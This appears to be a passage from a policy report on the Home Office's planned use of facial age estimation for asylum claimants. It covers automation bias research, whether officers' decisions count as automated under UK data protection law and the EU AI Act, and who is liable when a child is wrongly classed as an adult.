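Asking officers to judge first has the most direct support, from Agudo and colleagues and from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The latter study tested designs that made people think before they took a program's advice. One required an initial decision before showing the recommendation, another made people wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. People followed wrong recommendations less often with these designs than when the program simply showed its advice and an explanation, but they still followed some. They also liked these designs less, so a busy unit might drop them if it is free to change its own routine.

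An officer who has already signed a judgement of "significantly over 18" may defend it when a low estimate appears. Committing to a judgement before seeing the estimate can protect a child from a wrong estimate, but it can also lead the officer to dismiss a correct one.

Another option is to show uncertainty, for example with a range instead of a single age. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed people a program's confidence score for each case. The scores helped people judge when to trust the program, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge of their own that makes up for the program's mistakes.

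An officer who learns that an estimate is uncertain has to rely on other evidence. An officer who has talked to the claimant through an interpreter and heard a social worker's opinion has some, but the evidence of one who has only looked at the claimant largely overlaps with the software's. Unlike in the experiment, a wide range could still protect children at the border, because an officer who remains unsure has to treat the person as a child.

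Training works best when people experience the program's failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants managed a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly. This experience reduced complacency but didn't remove it, and the size of the effect is uncertain with so few participants.

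A slide presentation warning officers about automation bias is likely to help less. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help users "remain aware" of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough, because the bias also comes from how an organisation arranges its work and what it rewards. An officer at Dover who knows about automation bias may still rely too heavily on an estimate when twenty people are waiting.

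A little knowledge of AI might even make officers' judgement worse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national security-themed identification task. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with some knowledge were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short course that explains how facial age estimation works, without making officers practise on cases it gets wrong, could move them from slight distrust to over-reliance.

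To provide that kind of practice, the Home Office would need photographs of young people whose ages it knows, preferably from the countries most claimants come from, and the software's incorrect age estimates for them. It already has some such photographs, since its evaluation used pictures of asylum seekers. Cases that councils later overturned would be especially useful because they show which children officers tend to misjudge.

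The evidence for extra time alone is weaker. A waiting period was one of several designs that helped in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but it lasted seconds and gave people a chance to think about a problem they could solve. An officer can't tell someone's age by looking at the same face for longer. Extra time would help more if officers used it to find an interpreter, ask about school and family, or let the claimant sleep before being photographed. The Home Office promotes the software partly because it is quick, so there will be pressure to use the time it saves for the next case.

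Some evidence also supports the Home Office's argument that officers will take care because they remain responsible. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. But they were answering for results that someone was going to check, whereas officers in Kent were answering mainly for complete paperwork. According to GMIAU's quotation from the inspection report, the officers' managers did not accept that there was anything to learn when a council found that an "adult" was a child.

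## When the law counts a decision as automated

The Home Office says that facial age estimation will assist its officers and will not automate their decisions. UK data protection law has no separate category for a tool that assists. It treats a decision as solely automated when no person takes a meaningful part in it. An officer's signature alone does not count as a meaningful part, but an officer can take a meaningful part and still be strongly influenced by the software.

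### The test since February 2026

Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, used to ban organisations from making important decisions about people by automated means alone, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, the person had explicitly consented or another law authorised it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organisations may now automate important decisions if they provide certain safeguards, although a stricter rule applies to sensitive kinds of data.

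The safeguards are compulsory only when a decision is both significant and solely automated. Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or affects them to a similar degree. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

An initial age decision is significant because it affects whether a council must house the person and whether officials may detain them. A decision to treat someone as a child is also significant, since Article 22A covers good effects as well as bad ones. The Act's separate rules for law enforcement cover only adverse effects.

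The Home Office could not easily argue that the decision is too provisional to count. Under the EU's version of the law, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for fully automated decisions about drivers, many of which only suspended their accounts temporarily. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

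The Home Office guide also states that the technique "does not rely on personal information". This may mean that the software uses nothing about the claimant except the photograph. But a photograph of a known claimant is personal information, and POST confirms that the UK GDPR covers facial age estimation for this reason.

Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate something about a person. The legal definition gives examples such as health, behaviour and performance at work. It doesn't mention age, but the list is not exhaustive, so an age estimate probably counts. The more a finding that someone is an adult rests on the estimate, the harder it is to call the officer's part meaningful. But an officer can consider a profile and still make a real decision, so the use of profiling does not settle whether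 the decision is automated.

Parliament wrote a much weaker test for the intelligence services in the same section of the Act. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that test, a decision would not count as entirely automated if an officer could have rejected the estimate, even if the officer never considered doing so. Article 22A requires human involvement to be meaningful, so the Home Office cannot satisfy it just by showing that officers were free to disagree.

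Ministers can change which decisions count as automated. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, declaring that there is or is not meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. The government could use this power to require officers to record their own view before seeing an estimate. It could also declare that an officer's signature counts as meaningful involvement, which would change the decision's legal classification but not how much officers rely on the software.

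### What makes an officer's part meaningful

The Act does not define "meaningful". The most detailed interpretation is in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026 by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO (2026) took comments until 29 May. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the previous guidance remains available until the new text is final, and that the new text will then inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

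The ICO had not finalised the draft by 13 November, when its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), listed guidance on AI and automated decision-making as "forthcoming". The draft is a good sign of what the regulator expects, but the wording could change before the software is used at the border.

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

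- review the decision at a point where this has an actual impact on the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

The person should carry out this review in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as human involvement. The ICO also tells organisations to record how a person took part.

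A border officer would easily meet some of these conditions, because the officer has the authority to decide and does so before anyone sends the claimant to adult accommodation. The officer's training is less certain. Understanding the software's "logic" could reasonably mean knowing its typical error for a 17-year-old, the groups for which it is least accurate and the effect of a dark photograph. An officer who knows none of this has little basis for deciding how much weight to give the estimate. Understanding the logic cannot mean knowing why the software estimated one boy's age at 23, because nobody can fully explain that.

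The ICO gives the example of a human resources manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing records from an automated clocking-in system, and considers the manager's involvement meaningful. But that manager could check the records, perhaps by asking a colleague when the employee arrived. An officer cannot check an age estimate in the same way. To be meaningfully involved, the officer has to consider other evidence, such as the claimant's account or a social worker's opinion, and be willing to act on it.

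The ICO's own work shows that an organisation's description of its system is a poor guide to whether its decisions are automated. In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO says that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support". It takes this as a sign that truly automated decisions are uncommon, because many of these systems keep some human involvement. But after speaking to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. The employers often did not realise this, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

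### Three ways to use the estimate

If each officer judges a claimant's age before seeing the software's estimate, and is then free to keep or change that judgment, the decision is almost certainly not solely automated. The officer has met the claimant, reached a conclusion without the software and kept the power to act on it. This could change if the first judgment became a formality, for example if officers wrote "unsure" for everyone and then copied the estimate, though that pattern would at least be visible in the written record.

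The legal position is much less certain if officers see the estimate first and rarely depart from it. The Home Office could argue that they still met every claimant, listened to an interpreter and could have disagreed. A claimant could reply that a review that almost never changes anything has no "actual impact on the outcome". Either could be right, because officers who rarely disagree with the software may be deferring to it or may have reached the same answer without it. In the thousand-person example, officers who never saw the estimates reached the same answer as the software for 632 people.

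A court would probably find the officers' involvement meaningful if they questioned the claimant, considered other evidence and sometimes rejected an estimate for stated reasons. It probably would not if they spent two minutes with each person and their notes repeated the estimate. The test applies to each decision separately, so a careful officer's finding might pass while a tired colleague's fails.

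Laux and Ruschemeier argue that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision, and that a single decision will rarely be enough to show automation bias. They suggest that experts could examine working conditions and records, including how long each decision took.

Even strong influence may not make a decision solely automated. In the thousand-person example, officers who deferred to the software in half of all disagreements misclassified more children than officers who kept their own view. But they still rejected its estimate in 184 cases, so it would be unfair to call their involvement a token gesture. The Home Office could therefore be right that its officers' decisions are not automated in law, even if critics are right that the software would cause officers to misjudge more children.

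The case for calling a decision automated is strongest when the estimate sorts people before any officer examines them. Suppose people with low estimates go straight to a council as children, while two officers examine everyone with a high estimate. On the earlier figures, the software alone would decide the initial outcome for 440 of the 1,000 people. Those decisions would probably be solely automated, because no officer would have considered them before they took effect. They would also be significant, even though they would benefit the children among the 440.

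A hospital example in the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) supports this. Software sorts incoming patients by urgency, and the ICO treats the sorting as automated decision-making if no person is meaningfully involved, even though staff will presumably see the patients later. In *AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*, the law firm Edwin Coe similarly says employers are "very likely in scope" if software removes candidates before a person sees their applications.

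The Home Office might answer that an officer began the process by doubting the person's age, but that doubt only determines whose photograph is analysed. It might also argue that the software merely applies a cut-off chosen by people. The ICO accepts that a system applying a simple rule, such as rejecting a type of payment card that a shop doesn't take, is not making its own decision. An age cut-off is different because the software must first evaluate the person's face.

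If two officers properly examine a person with a high estimate, an adult finding is not solely automated, but the software has already taken away that person's chance of going straight to a council as a child. In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on decisions made in several stages, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out that an early automated step can rule out some outcomes before a person makes the last decision, and that a mostly human process can be fully automated for some of the people in it. They doubt that courts or regulators will find a clear and consistent way to apply the law to such processes.

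The rule that protected children best in the thousand-person example allows the estimate only to block an adult finding. It would change the outcome for the 104 people whom officers judged to be adults but whose estimates were low. Officers would have met all of them but could not overrule the software. Those 104 decisions are arguably solely automated, while the adult findings that the estimate does not block are not. The most automated decisions would therefore be the ones that protect children, so whether a decision is legally automated is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous.

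### When a score is itself the decision

EU law may count more decisions as automated than UK law does when a person makes the final decision but relies heavily on a score. The main authority is the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA to explain its score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision, much as the Home Office says that its officers will decide.

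The court disagreed. It ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the summary in *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The EU judges worried that organisations could otherwise avoid the law by treating the score as mere preparation. Applicants would then be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would say it had not made the decision and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

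An age estimate resembles a credit score in that software calculates a number about a person and someone else uses it to make an important decision. If officers nearly always classed people as adults or children according to the estimate, the estimate itself could count as the automated decision under the court's reasoning. Laux and Ruschemeier stress that this can be true even if the person making the final decision has real power to decide otherwise.

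The ruling would therefore matter most where officers see the estimate before judging age themselves and rarely depart from it. Under the UK test, meeting the claimant might be enough to make the officers' involvement meaningful, but under the EU court's approach the meeting would matter less if the outcome still followed the estimate. Under both approaches, officers would be more than a formality if they judged age before seeing the estimate and often kept to their view.

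The SCHUFA case differs from the Home Office's plan because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. The Home Office plans to use the software itself and would have to answer for both the estimate and the decision, so a claimant would be less likely to find that no one could explain what had happened. But the court was also concerned that an organisation could avoid the rules by adding a person at the end of the process, and that concern applies just as strongly when one organisation produces the estimate and makes the decision.

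The ruling does not bind UK courts, because the EU court issued it nearly three years after the Brexit transition period ended. UK courts may take it into account, but it interprets the old Article 22, which no longer exists in UK law. Under Article 22A, a UK court must now look at the person's involvement in taking the decision, not at how strongly that person drew on a score.

A claimant could still reach a similar result through the ICO draft, which defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. An estimate of 24 fits that definition. But the claimant would also have to show that the estimate was significant in itself, and a number that officers often reject has no clear legal effect until someone acts on it. No UK court has ruled on this argument for facial age estimation.

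### What changes if the decision is automated

If the process were found to be solely automated, the Home Office would have to provide the four safeguards in Article 22C: giving claimants information about the decision and letting them make representations about it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. The finding would not by itself make the process unlawful.

People whom officers class as adults can already approach a local authority or submit new evidence. The safeguards would also give them the right to have a person at the Home Office reconsider the case on request. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO says this reviewer needs the same kind of training and authority as someone involved from the start, and all the relevant data, including any new evidence from the person affected.

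The safeguard's time limit is a weakness in age disputes. The ICO says an organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within one month, with up to two more months for complex cases. A 16-year-old could spend that time sharing a bedroom with adults. The safeguard would help much more if the Home Office kept claimants out of adult accommodation until the review was complete, but Article 22C does not require that.

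Explaining the decision would also be difficult. The ICO expects an explanation of the individual decision, including the factors that contributed to it. The Home Office could disclose the photograph, the estimate, the cut-off and the typical error for people of that age and region, but it could not say with confidence which facial features led the system to estimate an age of 23. A claimant could still use the disclosed information to show, for instance, that the photograph was badly lit or that the estimate was only just above the cut-off.

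EU law gives people a firmer right to an explanation. In a 2025 ruling described by Rijo, the Court of Justice said that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. They cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret, but must put that claim to a regulator or court. UK courts may take the ruling into account, but are not bound by it.

The ICO also tells organisations to monitor how often reviewers change automated decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. Home Office officers have had little such feedback on their own age decisions. If the department kept the process outside Article 22C by giving officers a real part in it, this advice would not apply, but the monitoring would still be useful.

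Claimants can therefore have fewer specific rights when the estimate influenced the decision but did not determine it. An officer who changed "possibly 17" to "significantly over 18" after seeing a high estimate may well have been meaningfully involved in the decision. The claimant would then have no right under Article 22C to information about the estimate or to a further human review. According to the ICO's draft impact assessment, central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. This duty also covers tools that only assist officers, but a general description of the software would not include the estimate made in a claimant's case.

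### Whether an age estimate is sensitive data

A stricter rule would apply if the estimate used special category data, which includes information about health and ethnic origin, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Article 22B bans solely automated significant decisions based even partly on such data, unless they meet one of a few conditions.

Facial age estimation probably does not use special category data, because the software does not identify anyone. The ICO's *Biometric recognition* links that category to systems that use biometric data to identify people uniquely, and POST concludes that age estimation generally falls outside it.

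There is some doubt about whether facial age estimation processes biometric data, because the software converts the face into numbers before it produces an age. Those numbers might be detailed enough to distinguish one person from another, even if the software soon deletes them. *Position* (2026), which argues that age estimation models do not process biometric data, says regulators have not resolved the issue. It notes that the ICO decided in 2022 that age estimation did not involve special category data, because nobody used it to identify people. But in its 2024 guidance, the ICO accepted that the protections for such data could extend to software capable of identifying a person, whatever the organisation using it intends.

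The ICO's *Expectations for age assurance and data protection compliance* likewise warns that some age checks rely on biometric data that can identify someone, such as those that match a passport photograph to a live face. If the Home Office used the same photograph to estimate a claimant's age and to confirm their identity, the identity check would involve special category data. The age estimate would probably still be a separate use with a different legal status.

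The department could also end up using special category data, depending on how it handles ethnicity. A face may suggest a person's ethnic origin, but under the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), an inference counts as special category data only if the organisation intends to make it or to treat people differently because of it. Using the same cut-off for everyone would probably avoid using such data. A separate cut-off for claimants from West Africa, meant to correct for the software's higher error rate, might not, because officials would be treating people differently according to something close to ethnic origin. Trying to make the software fairer could therefore make an automated decision harder to justify.

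The Home Office might still find a lawful way to automate the decision. Explicit consent would be a weak basis, because consent must be freely given, and a teenager who has just arrived by boat may feel unable to refuse an officer. The department would more likely argue that the law authorised the decision and that the decision served a substantial public interest. Under the ICO's broad interpretation of "authorised", Parliament need not have approved automation specifically, as long as the organisation has a legal power to pursue its purpose and automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to do so. But a court might doubt that automation was necessary when officers had been making the same decisions without it.

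If an officer is meaningfully involved in the decision, Article 22B does not apply. The Home Office would still need a legal justification for using any special category data, but it would not have to meet any of the extra conditions for automated decisions.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with tools that assist decisions. It imposes duties on high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps public authorities examine asylum applications. Calling a system assistive therefore does not take it off the list. It is less clear whether the list covers a tool used to decide age before anyone considers the asylum claim. A regulator could treat the age decision as a separate matter, or as part of the examination because it affects how officials later assess the claim.

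Jha argues that describing the Home Office tool as "assistive" puts it outside most rules for high-risk AI. In the EU, that description alone would not exempt the tool, but Article 6(3) of the AI Act might. It exempts systems listed as high-risk if they do not pose a significant risk of harm because, for example, they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. The exemption can also cover a system that checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to influence it without proper human review. A program that compared estimates with officers' recorded findings only to compile statistics might qualify on that basis.

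Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the exemption because suppliers judge whether their own systems qualify, and no regulator checks that judgement first. A supplier could describe its software as mere support even though users would probably defer to it. But under the Act, the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. If an age estimate counts as profiling, a supplier could not avoid the high-risk rules by calling the estimate preparatory.

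Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, the organisation using a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that an organisation could comply with the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling, because the court looked at how the whole process worked, not only at the oversight built into it.

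The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as asylum.

Neither date matters for claimants at Dover, because the AI Act does not govern the UK border. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review in the public sector, explains that the UK has no equivalent law, although the government has issued guidance on AI for public bodies. The Act could apply in northern France, where British officers apply the same age test on EU territory, because it can cover organisations outside the EU if their systems' output is used inside it. The Home Office would need to establish whether the Act applies before using the software there.

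## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose a 16-year-old boy from Eritrea reaches Dover by small boat in 2027, without papers. The software estimates his age at 21. Two officers who have seen the estimate talk to him and decide that he is significantly over 18. The Home Office houses him with adult men, then detains him, intending to remove him from the country. Months later, a council's social workers conclude that he was 16 when he arrived.

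A court might well decide that the officers were meaningfully involved, so the decision was not automated. That would not settle who has to answer for it, which can mean several things:

- making the decision
- being legally liable for it, and perhaps paying damages
- explaining it to Parliament, inspectors and the public
- deserving moral blame.

When the Home Office says that officers "remain responsible", it means that they make the decision. They do not necessarily pay compensation for a mistake, answer publicly for the software or deserve most of the blame.

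### The officers, the department and the supplier

The Home Office tells its staff that a "significantly over 18" finding is "the sole responsibility of the Home Office assessing officers". It wrote this with social workers in mind. Officers must weigh a social worker's opinion but must make the decision themselves. The sentence does not mention software. If the wording is the same in 2027, the two officers will be solely responsible for a finding that rests partly on an estimate they cannot check.

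The instructions use the same phrase about young people. If a claimant signs the form stating that he is an adult, withdrawing his claim to be a child is "the sole responsibility of the claimant". Officers must first make sure that he understands the consequences, and they must have no reason to think he is a child. But if an officer used an estimate of 21 to persuade a boy to sign, the file could show only that the boy had changed his mind.

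An immigration officer must authorise his detention, and may not be one of the officers who assessed his age. An officer who wasn't involved in the assessment will probably rely on the age already on file, and may never see the facial age estimate that helped to produce it.

Officials further from the border affect far more people because they select the supplier, set any cut-off and decide what officers must do when they disagree with an estimate. The rule for disagreements alone can greatly change how many children are classed as adults, as in the thousand-person example. None of these officials will sign the boy's letter, but ministers answer to Parliament for these choices.

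Legal liability normally falls on the Home Office. Claimants sue the Home Secretary, not the officer who signed the letter. In *R (BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), the UK Supreme Court quoted earlier detention guidance reminding staff that "liability for detention rests with the Home Office".

The boy would find it hard to hold the supplier, Cognitec, liable, because he has no contract with it and it neither classed him as an adult nor detained him. The Home Office might try to recover its losses from Akhter, the main contractor, but that would depend on the contract and on showing that something had gone wrong with the software. An estimate five years too high is not enough to show that, since Lighthouse Reports found that Cognitec's latest algorithm often overestimates 16-year-olds' ages in border photographs. If the software makes errors at the rate the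 customer already knew about, the supplier has delivered what the customer bought, and the customer is mainly responsible for using it despite those errors.

That would change if Cognitec had misdescribed its product or altered the algorithm without telling anyone. The public could struggle to find out, because the company says it is not allowed to comment on the project.

The people who review the tests have a narrower responsibility. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to review "testing and trial reports". If the laboratory overlooked a serious flaw in a trial, it would deserve some of the blame for the wrong decisions that followed. It would deserve much less blame if it reported the error rates correctly and ministers then chose a low cut-off.

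The department also used to get scientific advice from the Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee. Newswav's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* reports that the committee was disbanded in July 2025, the same month the government announced its plan. Patel and Golahmadi write that scientific advisers have accused the government of rushing to adopt AI for political reasons and of closing a committee to avoid criticism. The timing alone does not prove that motive, but the closure left fewer outside experts in a position to object before the department bought the software.

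The Chief Inspector can publicly criticise the Home Office but cannot overturn a decision about an individual. His 2025 report doesn't cover the plan to use facial age estimation, because inspectors finished their work before the Home Office had settled on it.

### Routes of challenge

On the day of the decision, officers must tell the boy that they do not accept his claimed age and give him form IS.97M, a letter about approaching a council, signed by an officer of at least the second officer's grade. They record their reasons on a separate form, ASL.3596, along with who assessed him and who countersigned. The instructions tell officers to complete this form but do not tell them to give it to him. If he later approaches a council, the Home Office should share both documents with it.

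He then has several ways to challenge the finding, or may have them later:

| Route | When | What it could achieve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence to the Home Office | Any time | A new decision on his age | Officials need only review the decision if the evidence has a realistic prospect of changing it |
| Council assessment | Any time | A finding that he is a child | He has to reach a council that will take up his case |
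| Judicial review of the officers' finding | Normally within three months | A court can quash the finding | He needs a lawyer and the court's permission |
| Claim for wrongful detention | During or after detention | Damages | He normally has to prove that he was under 18 |
| Asylum appeal | After a refusal | A tribunal may decide his age | It could come long after the harm |

The Nationality and Borders Act 2022 also creates a right to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal against an age assessment, but ministers had still not brought it into force when the Home Office published its instructions in June 2026. The department says these appeals will cover assessments by councils and the National Age Assessment Board. Once the right is in force, the boy could therefore appeal if a council also assessed him as an adult, but not against the two officers' original finding at the border.

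Once he is in adult accommodation, his referral to a council depends partly on whether staff think he may be a child. The Home Office's *Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), published on 19 June, requires the company running the accommodation to contact a Home Office team when a resident says he is a child. The team aims to reply within 24 hours, excluding weekends, and to confirm whether officers have already decided his age. If staff who see him every day still think he may be a child, or if he has submitted further representations, the company refers him to the council. Otherwise, staff need only direct him to a lawyer or give him the council's contact details.

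This is a sensible safeguard for a boy whose behaviour reveals his age after a few days, but it's much weaker for one who simply looks older than he is. Accommodation staff may misjudge his age from his face, as the software and the officers did, and he would then have to pursue the case himself. A charity can ask the Home Office about an earlier age decision, but only if he has come into contact with the charity and given written consent.

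Detention makes this harder. Department policy allows staff to keep someone who claims to be a child in adult detention if two officers have found him to be significantly over 18. The finding that exposed the boy to detention would therefore also be a reason to keep him there. While officials look into his claim, they should assess the risks and may limit his contact with adults.

In one situation, the Home Office tries to provide a second assessment without waiting for the young person to ask. If officials have classed someone as an adult on looks and manner and are considering prosecuting him for an immigration offence, such as piloting a small boat, the National Age Assessment Board tries to carry out a shortened Merton-compliant assessment, usually before arrest. The department says a quick arrest would limit the person's ability to approach a council and could put a child in an adult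 prison. Immigration detention also limits a person's ability to approach a council, but the department would need many more social workers to extend the safeguard to everyone it detains.

### Whether the boy would learn of the estimate

The boy can't challenge the software's part in the decision unless he knows that officers used it. He will remember being photographed, but officials also photograph asylum seekers for identity records. In its public guide, the Home Office does not promise to tell claimants that officers obtained an estimate, or what it was.

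The current paperwork would not reliably show it either. Officers could include the estimate in their reasons on the ASL.3596, but nothing yet requires them to. When accommodation staff or a council ask about an earlier age decision, the Home Office replies on a form with spaces for whether officers made one, its date and the grade or body responsible, but no space for an estimate.

He could ask for a copy of his personal data, but he would need to know to ask and might have to wait a month. The right to information about automated decisions would probably not apply, because officers took part in this one. In a judicial review, the Home Office would have to be candid with the court about how it reached the decision, so it should disclose the estimate then. But a lawyer advising him on whether to go to court would want to know about the estimate beforehand.

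The department could solve most of this by adding the estimate, the cut-off and the typical error to the letter. It would have to be more careful about what it sends to the council, because social workers who read "21" before meeting the boy may be influenced by that number, as officers might. They could do their own assessment first and look at the estimate afterwards.

### Detaining a child by mistake

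If the boy can prove his age, his strongest claim for compensation is for the detention. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Ali) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2017). Ali, who was from Sudan, reached Dover in a lorry in July 2014 and said he was 17. A chief immigration officer wrote that Ali's appearance and manner very strongly suggested he was significantly over 18.

The Home Office detained Ali again on 17 February 2015. Social workers in Wolverhampton had assessed him 11 days earlier and concluded that he was 16 or 17, but the Home Office did not receive their report until 23 February. The appeal concerned only the days before the report arrived. Both sides accepted that officers had reasonable grounds to believe Ali was an adult, and the Home Office accepted for the purposes of the case that he had in fact been a child.

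Since July 2014, the Immigration Act 1971 has allowed officials to hold an unaccompanied child awaiting removal for no more than 24 hours, in a short-term holding facility and under strict conditions. The Home Office argued that these limits did not protect someone whom officers reasonably believed to be an adult. The court disagreed "with some reluctance but no real doubt". The Act defines an unaccompanied child as a person who *is* under 18, without referring to anyone's belief about their age. Another condition in the same paragraph does depend on what an officer "reasonably believes", so Parliament had used those words where it wanted belief to count.

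Lawyers call this strict liability, because a reasonable mistake is no defence. In the boy's case, it would not matter whether the officers had been careful or how accurate the software usually was. The Home Office could not defend the detention by pointing to the estimate of 21, or by blaming an officer for giving it too much weight.

Strict liability also gives the Home Office a financial reason to act on low estimates. Lord Justice Davis thought the rule could encourage officials to assess age scrupulously and cautiously. If officers were sure that someone was an adult but the software estimated 16, the Home Office could decline to detain that person until a social worker had assessed them, without changing the age finding.

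The ruling has two serious limits. A claimant will ordinarily have to prove that he was under 18 at the time, which may take years if he has no papers. The ruling also helps only the minority of people classed as adults whom the Home Office detains. A boy who spends five months sharing a room with adult men, but is never detained, can't rely on *Ali* and would need another basis for damages, such as a breach of his human rights.

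### Challenging the policy

The boy's lawyers might also want to challenge the whole procedure to prevent more mistakes. The UK Supreme Court made this difficult in *BF (Eritrea)*, a case with facts close to his. BF went to the police in Tunbridge Wells in March 2014 and said he was 16. Two officers judged him to be significantly over 18, and the more senior one thought he looked in his mid-20s. The Home Office detained him for six months, and then for nearly three more in 2015.

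The evidence about his age conflicted. Italian records gave a date of birth that would have made him 26, which the Italian authorities said he had supplied himself. Social workers in Newport twice assessed him as an adult, but a third, independent assessment accepted that he had been 16. The Home Secretary disputed that assessment too. The boy in the example could face a similar dispute even if a council believed him.

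BF argued that the "significantly over 18" policy was unlawful because officers who followed it would still detain some children. In 2019 the Court of Appeal agreed. It asked whether the policy's wording created a real risk that officers would detain more than a minimal number of children, and whether better wording could avoid that risk. The judges thought officers should allow for an error of about five years. In response, the Home Office told officers to treat people as adults from their looks and manner only if they appeared to be 25 or over.

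The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in July 2021. It held that a policy is unlawful if it directs officials to act against their legal duty, but that ministers have no general duty to write policies that prevent every mistake. The policy in this case told officers to treat people they believed to be children as children, and gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. People whom officers misjudged could bring their own court cases.

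On that reasoning, a high error rate would not be enough to make a facial age estimation policy unlawful. The leaked evaluation might have been powerful evidence under the Court of Appeal's test, but under the Supreme Court's test lawyers would have to identify something in the new guidance that directed officers to act unlawfully. An obvious example would be an instruction to treat people as adults because of a high estimate, even when officers believed they were children.

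The judges also said that requiring officers to treat anyone who seemed under 23 or 25 as a child might be unlawful, because Parliament had told officers to treat people they judged to be adults as adults. The court did not decide that point, or whether the Home Office's duty to safeguard children could justify such a margin. The same objection could apply to the design that protected children best in the thousand-person example, in which a low estimate always blocks an adult finding. An instruction only to consider the estimate would be the easiest to defend under *BF (Eritrea)*, but it would make the software's influence harder to detect.

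BF's lawyers did not argue in the Supreme Court that the procedure was inherently unfair, so a claimant could still argue that it is unfair to rely on an estimate without disclosing it. A claimant could also argue that the policy unreasonably impedes access to the courts, which the court recognised can make a policy unlawful. The court found no such obstacle in BF's case, but officers in 2014 were not using facial age estimation software, and a claimant might never discover the software's part in a decision.

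### The duty to check for bias

A claimant could also challenge the department's preparations for using the software. The main precedent is *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), brought by Ed Bridges, whom South Wales Police had scanned twice with facial recognition. The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, but he won in the Court of Appeal. The Law Gazette reports that the judges found the police had not done enough to make sure the software was free of racial or gender bias.

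South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The police had no access to the manufacturer's information and had not tested the software properly, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police*, slides by Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty. The court held that the police could not rely on this lack of evidence to show they had met the duty.

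In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) describe the underlying problem as whether the government or the person affected should have to test for and prove discrimination. The answer matters to a teenager seeking asylum, who has one photograph and cannot test an algorithm on thousands of faces. After *Bridges*, he can complain that nobody checked the software for bias without first proving that it is biased.

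Under the principles listed in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, a public body cannot delegate the equality duty, so the Home Office can't leave it to Cognitec or the National Physical Laboratory. The duty also continues after a system goes into use. The Home Office would need to reassess the system when the supplier changed its algorithm, or when councils kept finding that officers had misjudged the ages of girls from one region.

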